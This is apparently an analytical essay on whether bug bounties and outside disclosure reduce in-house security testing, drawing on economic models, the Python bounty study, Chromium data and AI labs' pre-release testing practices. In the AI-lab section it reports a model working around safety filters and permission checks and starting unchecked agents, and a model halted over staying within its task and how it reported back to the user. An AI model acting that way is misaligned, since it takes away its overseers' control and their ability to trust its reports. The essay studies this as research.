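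A firm that offers a bounty cuts its own testing for two reasons. Without a bounty, every hacker who searches for flaws is a potential attacker, and the firm's testers are trying to prevent a large loss. A bounty replaces some of those losses with a smaller payment, so the firm gains less from finding a flaw first. It also attracts more searchers, so an extra hour of in-house work adds less to the firm's chance of finding a flaw before they do.

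Zhou and Hui illustrate their model with two hackers who always attack and 20 who will accept a bounty of 150,000. An attack would cost the firm 210,000, and each unit of effort costs everyone 10. Their formulas give the following results, where the newcomers are hackers who search only for the bounty:

| | No bounty | Bounty, no newcomers | Bounty, 100 newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's in-house effort | 4,324 | 3,599 | 3,458 |
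| Effort of each committed attacker | 4,327 | 4,341 | 4,296 |
| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw first | 71% | 58% | 57% |

The firm's in-house effort falls by 17% before any newcomers arrive, because the firm would now pay 150,000 for a discovery that could have cost it 210,000. The 100 newcomers reduce that effort only slightly more. The committed attackers search a little harder at first because the firm is competing less, then ease off when the newcomers join.

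Security still improves, because 20 of the 22 potential attackers now seek the bounty instead. Zhou and Hui prove that, in their model, any bounty worth the firm's money lowers the chance that someone misuses the flaw, even though the firm searches less itself. The firm still does some searching, because it pays no bounty for flaws its own staff find first. Zhou and Hui present this as an answer to critics who fear that bounties make firms complacent, but it answers them only partly, since the firm does search less.

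The proof also depends on the firm and the hackers searching a live system at the same time, with no release date and no period in which only the firm can look. It supports the claim that outsiders can make a released system safer while its owner does less work, but it does not establish that they would make up for testing the owner skipped before release. An attacker might find the flaw, or an accident might expose it, before any bounty hunter started work.

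### What an outside discovery costs

A simpler version of the race shows why disclosure can either raise or lower in-house effort. Hold the outsiders' total effort fixed at *y*. The firm chooses its own effort *x*, which costs *c* per unit, and loses L if an outsider finds the flaw first. It minimises:

- L × *y*/(*d* + *x* + *y*) + *c* × *x*

The fraction is the chance that an outsider is first. One more unit of in-house effort reduces the expected loss by L*y*/(*d* + *x* + *y*)² and costs *c*. Setting these equal gives *d* + *x* + *y* = √(L*y*/*c*), so the best in-house effort is:

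- *x* = √(L*y*/*c*) − *d* − *y*

If the formula gives a negative number, the firm does no testing. The table uses *c* = 1 and *d* = 1.

| What an outside find costs the firm (L) | Outside effort (*y*) | In-house effort (*x*) | Chance that an outsider is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (a bounty) | 4 | 5 | 40% |
| 100 (the starting case) | 4 | 15 | 20% |
| 225 (a public scandal) | 4 | 25 | 13% |
| 100 | 25 | 24 | 50% |
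| 100 | 81 | 8 | 90% |

In the first three rows, the same outsiders search equally hard, and only what happens after they find a flaw differs. If they report flaws privately for a bounty of 25, the firm cuts its effort from 15 to 5. If they cause a scandal that costs the firm 225, it raises its effort to 25. "More outside disclosure" could describe either change.

The last two rows hold the cost at 100 and change the amount of outside searching. With a few outsiders, the firm has a good chance of winning the race and something to lose, so more competition makes it work harder. Its effort peaks at 24, when outsiders have an even chance of being first. Beyond that point, outsiders will probably win whatever the firm does, so paying for more testers makes less sense. When *y* is above about 98, the firm gives up.

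A real bounty would change both quantities, since it lowers the cost to the firm of each outside find and attracts more searchers. If a bounty of 25 for private reports raised outside effort from 4 to 25, the firm would stop testing. If the same 25 units of effort came from people whose finds each caused a public scandal costing the firm 225, the firm would raise its own effort to 49.

Most companies hear of some outside finds through a bounty and others through scandals. Suppose outside effort stays at 4, and each find costs the firm 25 if it arrives through the bounty and 225 if it becomes a scandal. The average cost is 100 when five in eight finds arrive through the bounty. If the bounty's share is larger, the firm tests less than in the starting case, and if it is smaller, the firm tests more. A lab that moved reports from social media into a confidential programme could therefore reduce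 its own incentive to test, even if the number of people looking for flaws stayed the same.

The cost of a find can also differ greatly from the advertised bounty. Zhou and Hui give the example of Uber, which paid $100,000 to a hacker who extorted it over a vulnerability, although its bounty programme listed a maximum reward of $10,000. For a listed company, L would include any fall in the share price. Telang and Wattal did not find a smaller fall when vendors announced flaws they had discovered themselves, so publicity gives companies more incentive to test before release than to look for flaws afterwards and announce them.

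Bounties attract worthless reports as well as useful ones. In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) extended the model of Gal-Or and colleagues to include the vendor's cost of sorting through reports and the hackers' cost of taking part. They wrote in response to a surge of low-quality submissions, many of them generated by AI. One platform, Bugcrowd, reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. Platforms reacted by requiring deposits, limiting submissions and asking for working demonstrations.

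In the base case, such rules reduce the number of expert hackers from about 26 to 9. The vendor has fewer reports to sort but suffers more attacks, because attackers don't use the platform and so don't face its rules. If sorting costs nothing, the rules raise the vendor's total costs from 13.1 to 14.3. With a moderate sorting cost, the two effects almost cancel out, and once sorting costs exceed a threshold, the vendor gains from the rules.

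Sorting costs don't necessarily lead the firm to test more, though. In the simplified race, a sorting cost that depends only on how hard outsiders search gives the firm a reason to close the bounty but not to hire testers, because more in-house testing wouldn't lower it. Sorting can even reduce testing. When Zhou and Hui add invalid reports to their model, the firm has to use part of its in-house effort to check them, which leaves less for finding flaws.

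### When a firm tests too little, and when too much

Society doesn't always lose when a firm puts less effort into in-house testing. If outsiders can find a flaw for half the cost, having the firm's own staff do all the searching is wasteful. Zhou and Hui compare the firm's choices with those of a planner who wants to minimise the total of attack losses, in-house effort and hackers' effort. The planner doesn't count the bounty as a cost because it only moves money from the firm to a hacker.

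The firm differs from the planner in two respects. First, it wants to avoid paying the bounty, so its staff search partly to find flaws before friendly hackers do, which pushes its effort too high. Second, it ignores the hours that hackers spend searching. If the firm is much better than hackers at finding flaws, society would save by having its staff do more of the work, and the firm's effort is then too low. Zhou and Hui show that the firm tests too little if its cost of searching is below a threshold and too much if it is above. The bounty is never too large and often too small, because the firm ignores the benefits to hackers who give up attacking.

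Governments could respond by fining firms for breaches or by subsidising their bounties. A fine raises the cost of an attack to the firm, so the firm offers a larger bounty and also tests more. A subsidy reduces what the firm pays when a bounty hunter finds a flaw, so the firm offers a larger bounty but tests less. Zhou and Hui therefore prefer fines for efficient firms and subsidies for inefficient ones. The wrong choice can make matters worse. For example, if a government subsidises the bounties of a firm with excellent testers, the firm may shift work to hackers who do it less well.

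It is hard to say which side of the threshold an AI lab is on. The lab has the model before anyone else, and it has internal records and plenty of computing power. These probably make it the more efficient tester for many dangerous abilities, and the risk there is that it will test too little. But it may be far less efficient at finding bad medical advice in a language that none of its staff speak. Zhou and Hui's model includes only one flaw and one cost of searching for it, so it can't be used to work out how a lab should divide its effort between these two kinds of problem.

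### What the models leave out

Zhou and Hui assume that the firm can repair the flaw immediately and at no cost. An AI lab that trains a model to refuse a particular jailbreak may find that a reworded version still works. The lab has then paid the bounty but still bears some of the risk, so it loses more from an outside find than the bounty alone. But it can't fully remove the flaws its own testers find either, which makes those finds less valuable too. Incomplete repair could therefore increase or reduce in-house testing. It does weaken the argument for selling first and fixing later, which assumes that the patch solves the problem for customers.

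The race also assumes that the firm bears the full loss from an attack. Suppose instead that an attack causes a loss of 100, of which the firm bears 25 and its users bear 75. In the simplified example, the firm then chooses an effort of 5, as it did when outsiders reported the flaw for a bounty of 25. The bounty case is crowding out, and a hacker who reports the flaw prevents the attack. When the firm tests less because its users bear most of the loss, the problem is moral hazard, and an attack leaves those users with a loss of 75.

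The people harmed by an AI model may not be the lab's customers. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled a lab whose new model can help both attackers and defenders of other companies' software. The lab weighs the defenders' welfare against the cost of delaying release, and does best by giving defenders access first. Mozilla, for instance, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. But Landolt and colleagues assume the lab cares about the defenders. A lab that cared only about its own losses would have less reason to wait, and a bounty for flaws in its own model wouldn't make it pay for the damage from attacks on another company's browser.

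Neither bounty model includes competition, but the 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* does. In a market with two firms, the one whose product offers customers more value always releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but it invests more in patches. In the simplified race, a rival's approaching launch would raise *c*, the cost of each unit of testing, because delay would lose the company more sales. If *c* rises from 1 to 4 while L stays at 100 and *y* at 4, in-house effort falls from 15 to 5.

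Competition can also encourage safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier could still invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of the safety it provided to others. Outside disclosure might change this if customers could tell whether a failure came from the model or the product, but Tsoy mainly compares who is paid for safety, not who finds the flaws.

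In-house effort could fall from 15 to 5 for at least three reasons: discoveries by friendly hackers cost the company little, users bear most of the losses, or a rival has made delay costly. Someone who saw only the fall could not tell which reason applied.

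## What happened to in-house effort when outsiders were paid to look for software flaws?

Researchers can tell whether outside testing reduces in-house effort only if they know how many flaws insiders found before and after outsiders were paid. Companies seldom publish either figure. They also choose when to open a bounty, and if a company opens one while reorganising its security team, the bounty may not have caused any change in testing that follows. The closest direct test avoids both problems because it uses an open-source project whose records are public and whose members had no say in the bounty.

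Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026), in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, studied the programming language Python. (Zhou and Hui also wrote the model in which a firm that offers a bounty searches less for its own flaws.) A small official team of maintainers, rather than a company, controls Python's code, and anyone else may report bugs or suggest improvements on a public website. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and the bounty company HackerOne launched the Internet Bug Bounty, which offered outsiders $500 to $5,000 for reporting unknown vulnerabilities in Python and several other widely used open-source programs. The maintainers judged the reports, so they did not claim rewards themselves. An independent panel chose the software without telling Python's maintainers beforehand, so the maintainers could not have changed their habits in anticipation.

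### Python against Java

Python's maintainers might have reported fewer bugs after 2013 even without the bounty, for instance because Python was maturing. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They measured the change in reporting among Python's maintainers and subtracted the change over the same period among a similar group the bounty did not affect, the maintainers of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. The bounty left Java out, possibly because Oracle, which has a commercial version, already supported it. The method assumes that reporting by the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the bounty. It did so before November 2013, which supports the assumption without proving it.

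The data run from January 2012 to December 2019 and cover bug reports, which describe something that doesn't work, and enhancement reports, which propose a new feature or an improvement. The bounty never paid for enhancement reports. The averages for all 92 Python and 272 Java maintainers in the data already show the pattern.

| Reports per maintainer per month | Before the bounty | After | Change |
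|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports, Python | 0.50 | 0.36 | −29% |
| Bug reports, Java | 1.52 | 1.45 | −4% |
| Enhancement reports, Python | 0.42 | 0.32 | −23% |
| Enhancement reports, Java | 0.43 | 0.51 | +19% |

Relative to Java's, Python's bug reports fell by 26% (0.71 ÷ 0.96 = 0.74) and its enhancement reports by 35% (0.77 ÷ 1.19 = 0.65).

For their main estimates, Zhou and colleagues paired 75 Python maintainers with 75 Java maintainers who, before the bounty, had similar reporting frequency, report length, code contributions and experience. The Python maintainers' bug reports fell by 48% relative to those of the Java maintainers, and their enhancement reports fell by 38%.

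The estimated fall in bug reports is nearly twice the raw figure, so its size depends a good deal on the method. Zhou and colleagues still found a fall when they used the full, unmatched sample, and when they replaced the Java group with maintainers of separate Python libraries that the bounty didn't cover.

There was no clear sign that maintainers' bug reports got better as they became fewer. The reports were not significantly longer, more often valid or more likely to include a proposed fix, and the fixes were no more substantial. Maintainers also made fewer changes to Python's code.

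### Harder bugs or less searching?

A fall in maintainers' bug reports doesn't by itself show that outsiders crowded out in-house effort. Suppose a maintainer spends 100 hours a year looking for bugs and finds one every ten hours. If outsiders find the easy ones, so that each remaining bug takes 20 hours to find, the maintainer's reports drop from ten to five a year even though the maintainer still spends 100 hours looking.

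Zhou and colleagues think that something like this happened. Their evidence comes from Python's "buildbot", an automated tool that repeatedly builds and tests the software on different systems. When a test fails, a maintainer looks into it and may file a bug report that mentions the tool. These reports fell after the bounty began. Paying outsiders doesn't change how an automated tool runs its tests, so the fall should mean that bugs had become fewer or harder to find.

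One weakness of this evidence is that a person still has to follow up the error and write the report, so the count would also have fallen if the maintainers had become less willing to do so. The timing is also hard to explain by outsiders using up the easy bugs, because the maintainers' bug reports dropped as soon as the bounty started, when outsiders had had little time to do that.

The fall in enhancement reports needs a separate explanation, since nobody was paying outsiders for those and maintainers could have used the time they saved on bugs to design new features. Zhou and colleagues suggest that maintainers had been getting ideas from hunting for bugs, because they learned about parts of the code they didn't normally work on. The bugs that maintainers reported were spread over more of Python's modules than the bugs they fixed.

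To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues needed something that made maintainers report more bugs for reasons unrelated to how much free time they had. They used the number of errors the buildbot detected each month. When these errors led maintainers to write more bug reports, the maintainers also proposed more enhancements. The researchers also surveyed the 92 maintainers. Most of the 13 who replied agreed at least somewhat that knowledge from bug reporting helped them write enhancement reports, but this was a small group, drawn from the most active maintainers.

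The two explanations are not fully consistent. If the maintainers had searched for as long as before but found less, they would still have been exploring the code and should have kept much of the learning. The loss of enhancement ideas is therefore a hint that they searched less, though some of the learning may come from tracking a bug to its cause and writing it up.

Maintainers may also have reported less because they resented working unpaid beside people who were earning rewards. Zhou and colleagues could not measure motivation directly, but they found that maintainers who had signed up for updates on new reports also reported less. Signing up suggests that these maintainers were still interested in Python. The bounty did not overload the team with outsiders' reports, since the number of reports that each maintainer had to resolve went down.

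### What Python gained and lost

The total number of bug reports stayed roughly stable, because outsiders' extra reports nearly made up for the ones the maintainers no longer wrote. Outsiders did not make up for the missing enhancement reports, so Python received fewer of these overall. It also received fewer code changes that add new functions.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bounty improved security, because bugs became harder to find. They base this on the buildbot rather than on a count of attacks on Python users. The growing scarcity of bugs is a little puzzling, because the community as a whole was reporting no more of them than before. Perhaps the outsiders' reports included more of the serious flaws, since the bounty paid only for vulnerabilities. If so, Python traded some of its maintainers' general bug-finding for a more concentrated search by outsiders, and may well have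 become safer as a result.

The 48% fall is in all bug reports, which cover security flaws as well as ordinary malfunctions and crashes that earned no bounty. It does not mean that the maintainers did 48% less security testing.

### From volunteers to a company's testers

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence from companies. Python's maintainers are mostly volunteers who contribute because they enjoy it or want the software to improve, and no manager can tell them to keep looking for bugs. According to Zhou, Hui and Kwon's *Online Appendix for "Incentivizing Crowds and Inter-Group Spillovers"*, only two of them were paid to maintain Python full-time. Excluding those two did not change the results, but two people are too few to show how paid staff would react.

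A company can order its testers to keep working regardless of what outsiders find. Unlike Python, it can also eliminate their jobs. A volunteer who loses interest reports fewer bugs for a while, but a finance director who decides that bounty hunters are cheaper can cut a whole team. Testing by employees could therefore hold up better than volunteer testing or collapse more completely, depending on what managers conclude from the outsiders' success.

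The sponsors of the Internet Bug Bounty paid the hunters, so Python saved nothing by finding a flaw first and didn't have to fund rewards from its own testing budget. A company that runs its own bounty has a reason to test more, because it avoids paying a reward for any flaw it finds first, but paying rewards can also leave it less money for testing.

The study's most important limitation as evidence about public disclosure is that publicity hardly changed. People reported most Python bugs on a public website both before and after November 2013. The study isolates the effect of paying outsiders, and it can't show what would happen if newspapers began reporting the failures of an organisation that had kept them quiet. That kind of exposure might push a company to test more.

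Two explanations, fewer easy bugs and less learning, could still apply inside a company. If outsiders have found the simple flaws, a paid tester will also find fewer flaws per hour. And engineers who stop searching a product for flaws may come to understand it less well, which would be a loss even if the hunters caught every flaw the engineers missed. Python's bounty ended in September 2021, but the data stop almost two years earlier, so they cannot show whether the maintainers went back to their old habits.

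### When the insiders got a better tool

In 2026 the balance shifted from outsiders toward insiders at some of the world's largest software companies. In April, Anthropic gave a group of American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Members of the programme, called Project Glasswing, could use the model for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software. The 12 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic's terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent researchers did not get access.

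*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public vulnerability records to compare these 13 members with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. Advisories and other sources often name who found a flaw, so Mosk could also estimate how much of the increase came from the members' in-house work.

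| Who found the flaw | Flaws disclosed per member per month, before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 4 | 32 |
| Outsiders | 18 | 54 |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 29 | 116 |

These are simple averages, so the biggest companies dominate them, and they are not adjusted for changes elsewhere. That is why the total roughly quadruples while the main estimate is a 120% increase. The counts of flaws that companies found themselves are probably too low in both columns, because companies often publish flaws without crediting anyone.

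Finding more flaws did not slow repairs, at least among flaws that became public. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' finds to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor fixes it. Relative to other vendors, members took no longer to fix flaws than before, and Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this measure leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed, whereas Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. The companies may have been finding flaws much faster than they could fix them.

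Mosk then followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one vulnerability published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, compared with researchers who hadn't worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. In Python, insiders reported less when outsiders arrived, whereas here insiders improved and established outsiders moved to other companies' code. Both responses make sense if insiders and outsiders compete for some of the same flaws.

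Despite the 57% fall, outside reports to members roughly tripled overall, mostly thanks to people who had no credits in 2024. Perhaps publicly available AI tools had made it easier for newcomers to start. The fall was small in absolute terms. For a researcher who had done most of their 2024 work on members' code, it came to about one fewer flaw there every two years. Some of the fall may have begun before Glasswing, since these researchers' reports on members' code were already gradually declining during 2025.

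There are also reasons to be cautious about the 120% estimate. Anthropic chose the members, and the Chinese firms compared with them were smaller and worked under different disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large companies from other countries, the increase was only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence, although that comparison had to stop in May 2026 because some of those companies may have gained access in June. Some of the effect may also be due to Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model released in February that Chinese firms could not use either. When Mosk accounted for that model, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 63%.

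Unlike the Python study, Glasswing covers companies with paid security teams. These teams published eight times as many of their own finds while outside reports tripled, so the increase in outside reports plainly did not stop them from looking. But the number of finds is a poor measure of in-house effort here, because a company that leaves a model to read its code overnight could find far more flaws with fewer staff. The records also leave out flaws that a company removed before release, and they don't separate flaws it might have caught before release from those it could only have found later.

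### Do insiders and outsiders find the same flaws?

If insiders and bounty hunters find much the same flaws, a company loses little by cutting its own team. Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, checked whether the two groups do so in Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of the code for Google's Chrome browser. Google has paid bounties for Chromium flaws since January 2010. Of the 21,169 valid security reports the paper covers, made between 2008 and early 2021, 9,537 came from outsiders, 4,127 from Google's staff and 7,505 from Google's automated tools.

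The flaws that staff and outsiders reported differed significantly on every characteristic the researchers tested, including severity, type of weakness and the part of the browser affected. Some of these differences were large, though with thousands of reports even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Among flaws in the version that ordinary people use, errors in handling the limits of a block of memory made up 43% of staff reports and 22% of outsiders'. User-interface flaws made up a larger share of outsiders' reports, and severe flaws made up a larger share of staff reports.

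*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger study that added the Firefox browser, found that two or more people independently reported about 9% of the vulnerabilities in the public versions of each browser. This figure understates how often someone else would eventually have found the same flaw, because it mostly counts reports made before the flaw was fixed. If Chromium's developers fix a flaw in a week, other people have only that week to find it.

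Outsiders also tended to look for flaws later, after the software was released. In Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in public versions and only 198 in development versions. For Firefox, the figures were 413 and 285. In the earlier study, about half of the reports from Google's automated tools concerned the newest development version, compared with 12% of outsiders' reports. So if Google had cut its testing of unreleased code because the bounty was going well, few bounty hunters would have been testing that code instead, and more flaws would have reached users before anyone found them. Atefi and colleagues recommend rewarding bounty hunters for spending more time on development versions.

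These studies support the view that bounty hunters complement an in-house team. They don't show that a bounty leaves the team's effort unchanged, because nobody knows what Google's staff would have looked for without one. The bounty could have caused the division of labour. Google's testers might have noticed that outsiders were good at finding flaws in the user interface and moved on to memory errors. If so, outsiders crowded them out of one part of the browser, and Chromium may have been better tested as a result. The two groups still left gaps, since the flaws attackers exploited differed significantly from those either group reported.

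### Do bounties displace basic security work?

Katie Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's bounty and the Hack the Pentagon programme, has warned that companies use bounties in place of more basic work. Computer Weekly's *Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns* reports her speech to a security conference in Krakow in 2018. She said that Google searches for "bug bounty" had that year overtaken searches for "penetration testing", in which a company hires professionals to attack its systems. She feared that bounties were replacing penetration tests.

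By her account, most bounties pay for simple, familiar flaws that a company could have found with commercial or even free tools. A typical example is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Companies that start a bounty often haven't considered how to prevent such flaws or strengthen their own teams. She also thought some companies paid for bugs mainly to show that they took security seriously.

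Moussouris's most original point is that large bounties could make it harder to hire and keep in-house testers. Some bounties had reached $250,000, and former employees could collect them after six months. Managers worried that their best people would leave, or never join, and look for flaws from outside instead. Outsiders would then crowd out in-house effort even if managers wanted to keep it, because skilled testers would cost more to employ. Moussouris considered this especially harmful for flaws in a product's basic design, which are very hard to correct once it is on sale. Her example was Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer chips that she thought the manufacturers should have prevented.

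This judgement comes from someone who has run such programmes, but the speech contains little evidence about testing budgets. Search trends show what people are curious about, and a company can buy penetration tests and run a bounty in the same year. If a bounty turns up many simple flaws, testing may already have been poor before it opened. Moussouris also said that Microsoft's bounty had made the reports it received more focused but hadn't increased their number. If so, outsiders' total effort there may not have changed much.

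The usual reply is that large companies keep their own security teams. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google, describes bounties as a complement to in-house security staff. Google could hardly run its programme without such staff, because its engineers assess every report and most reports lead to no change in a product. The Internet Bug Bounty likewise admitted only software with an active team that could handle reports. In the browser studies, insiders produced 52% of Chromium's security reports and 70% of Firefox's.

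That rebuts the claim that bounties replace in-house teams at companies like Google. But those teams might have been larger without bounties, and the same may not hold for smaller companies, some of which may open a bounty before they have hired anyone to fix the flaws outsiders report.

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. Wang and colleagues found that Google then received more high-value reports, both from experienced bug hunters who changed what they worked on and from skilled newcomers. But they counted only the flaws that outsiders submitted, and did not examine whether Google's own engineers then found more or fewer.

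## What do AI labs test before release, and is that testing shrinking?

AI labs publish hundreds of pages about the tests they run on a new model, but very little about the hours, staff or money those tests take. Researchers therefore can't count a lab's in-house effort the way they counted the bug reports of Python's maintainers. To judge whether testing is shrinking, they have to use less direct evidence, such as how long outside testers get with a model, what employees tell journalists and how often a lab holds a model back.

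### How Anthropic and OpenAI test a model

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in fields such as biology, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when acting as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's welfare and general capabilities.

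Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training. These include a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may appear to know less about them than it does. The company also monitors how the model behaves when staff use it. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

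Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds in biology and chemistry. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and the second if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long automated virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Experts also worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. In a third exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.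 Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the first threshold but not the second, partly because it produced few new ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, but it also uses outside testers' findings when it rates risks and decides whether to launch. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to examine how well the model could do AI research. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

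OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar mixture of human and automated tests. The company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, and used automated attackers to look for new ones. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, much as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Models of this class must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff can use them.

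Labs can have many kinds of outside organisations test their models. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists nine outside testers for a single developer. They include METR, companies that specialise in biosecurity and hacking, and government institutes in the United States and Britain. None had more than three weeks of continuous access before release.

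### What result would stop a release?

A dangerous result more often leads to stronger safeguards than to a cancelled launch. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a test in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, combined them to escape the barrier between the browser and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It strengthened its protections and released the model. Anthropic likewise treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first biological threshold, applied the corresponding safeguards, and judged the remaining risk low but not negligible.

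The labs also have a good deal of discretion in interpreting their results. In a test of how well models can run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Those objections are sensible, but a lab that wanted to launch on time would also have an incentive to find them.

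In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's next model, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that it is unclear what score would have triggered the second biological threshold. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, although he considers most of its decisions good. He disputes, for example, its decision about AI that speeds up AI research. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had argued that the threshold for this risk had not been crossed, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

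Readers can't easily check that estimate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR far more internal information than it does for an ordinary evaluation, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other AI developers. Competition can therefore keep evidence about testing from the public even when the testing takes place.

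Labs have sometimes held back a model because of test results. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. In late September OpenAI halted the launch of a new model over concerns about whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported back to the user. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined these criteria. He wanted independent oversight so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

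### How long outside testers get

The best-known evidence of a decline in testing comes from insiders. According to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), another summary, attributes the claim to eight people familiar with the matter and adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

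When asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. A framework can set out what a lab intends to test, but it doesn't show how much time the lab gave those tests. About two months earlier, OpenAI had also changed the leadership of the internal group that decides what protections a model needs, though that alone doesn't mean fewer people were testing.

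Eight sources are hard to dismiss, but GPT-4 is an unusual baseline, and the time outside testers spent with later models hasn't fallen steadily. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with Claude's help and spot-checked. The last two come from METR, one of them from its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, which again reported ten business days of access (METR, 2026).

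| Release | Model | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | METR | 2–3 weeks |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week |
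| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 2 weeks |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 2 weeks |

METR's time with each model rose from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to two or three weeks since, while the time Anthropic gave UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, fell. Whether testing time seems to be growing or shrinking therefore depends on which tester is chosen. The table also omits models with no published testing duration, and it mixes the days a tester had access with the days it spent working. Google DeepMind appears only once in miclchen's list, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, which outside groups could test for "a number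 of weeks".

Even the longer periods are short by the standard of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Only GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before its release, comes close. Evaluators with too little time may be unable to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

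More time would not have solved every problem. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. As models improve, a two-week test with the same tasks reveals less about them.

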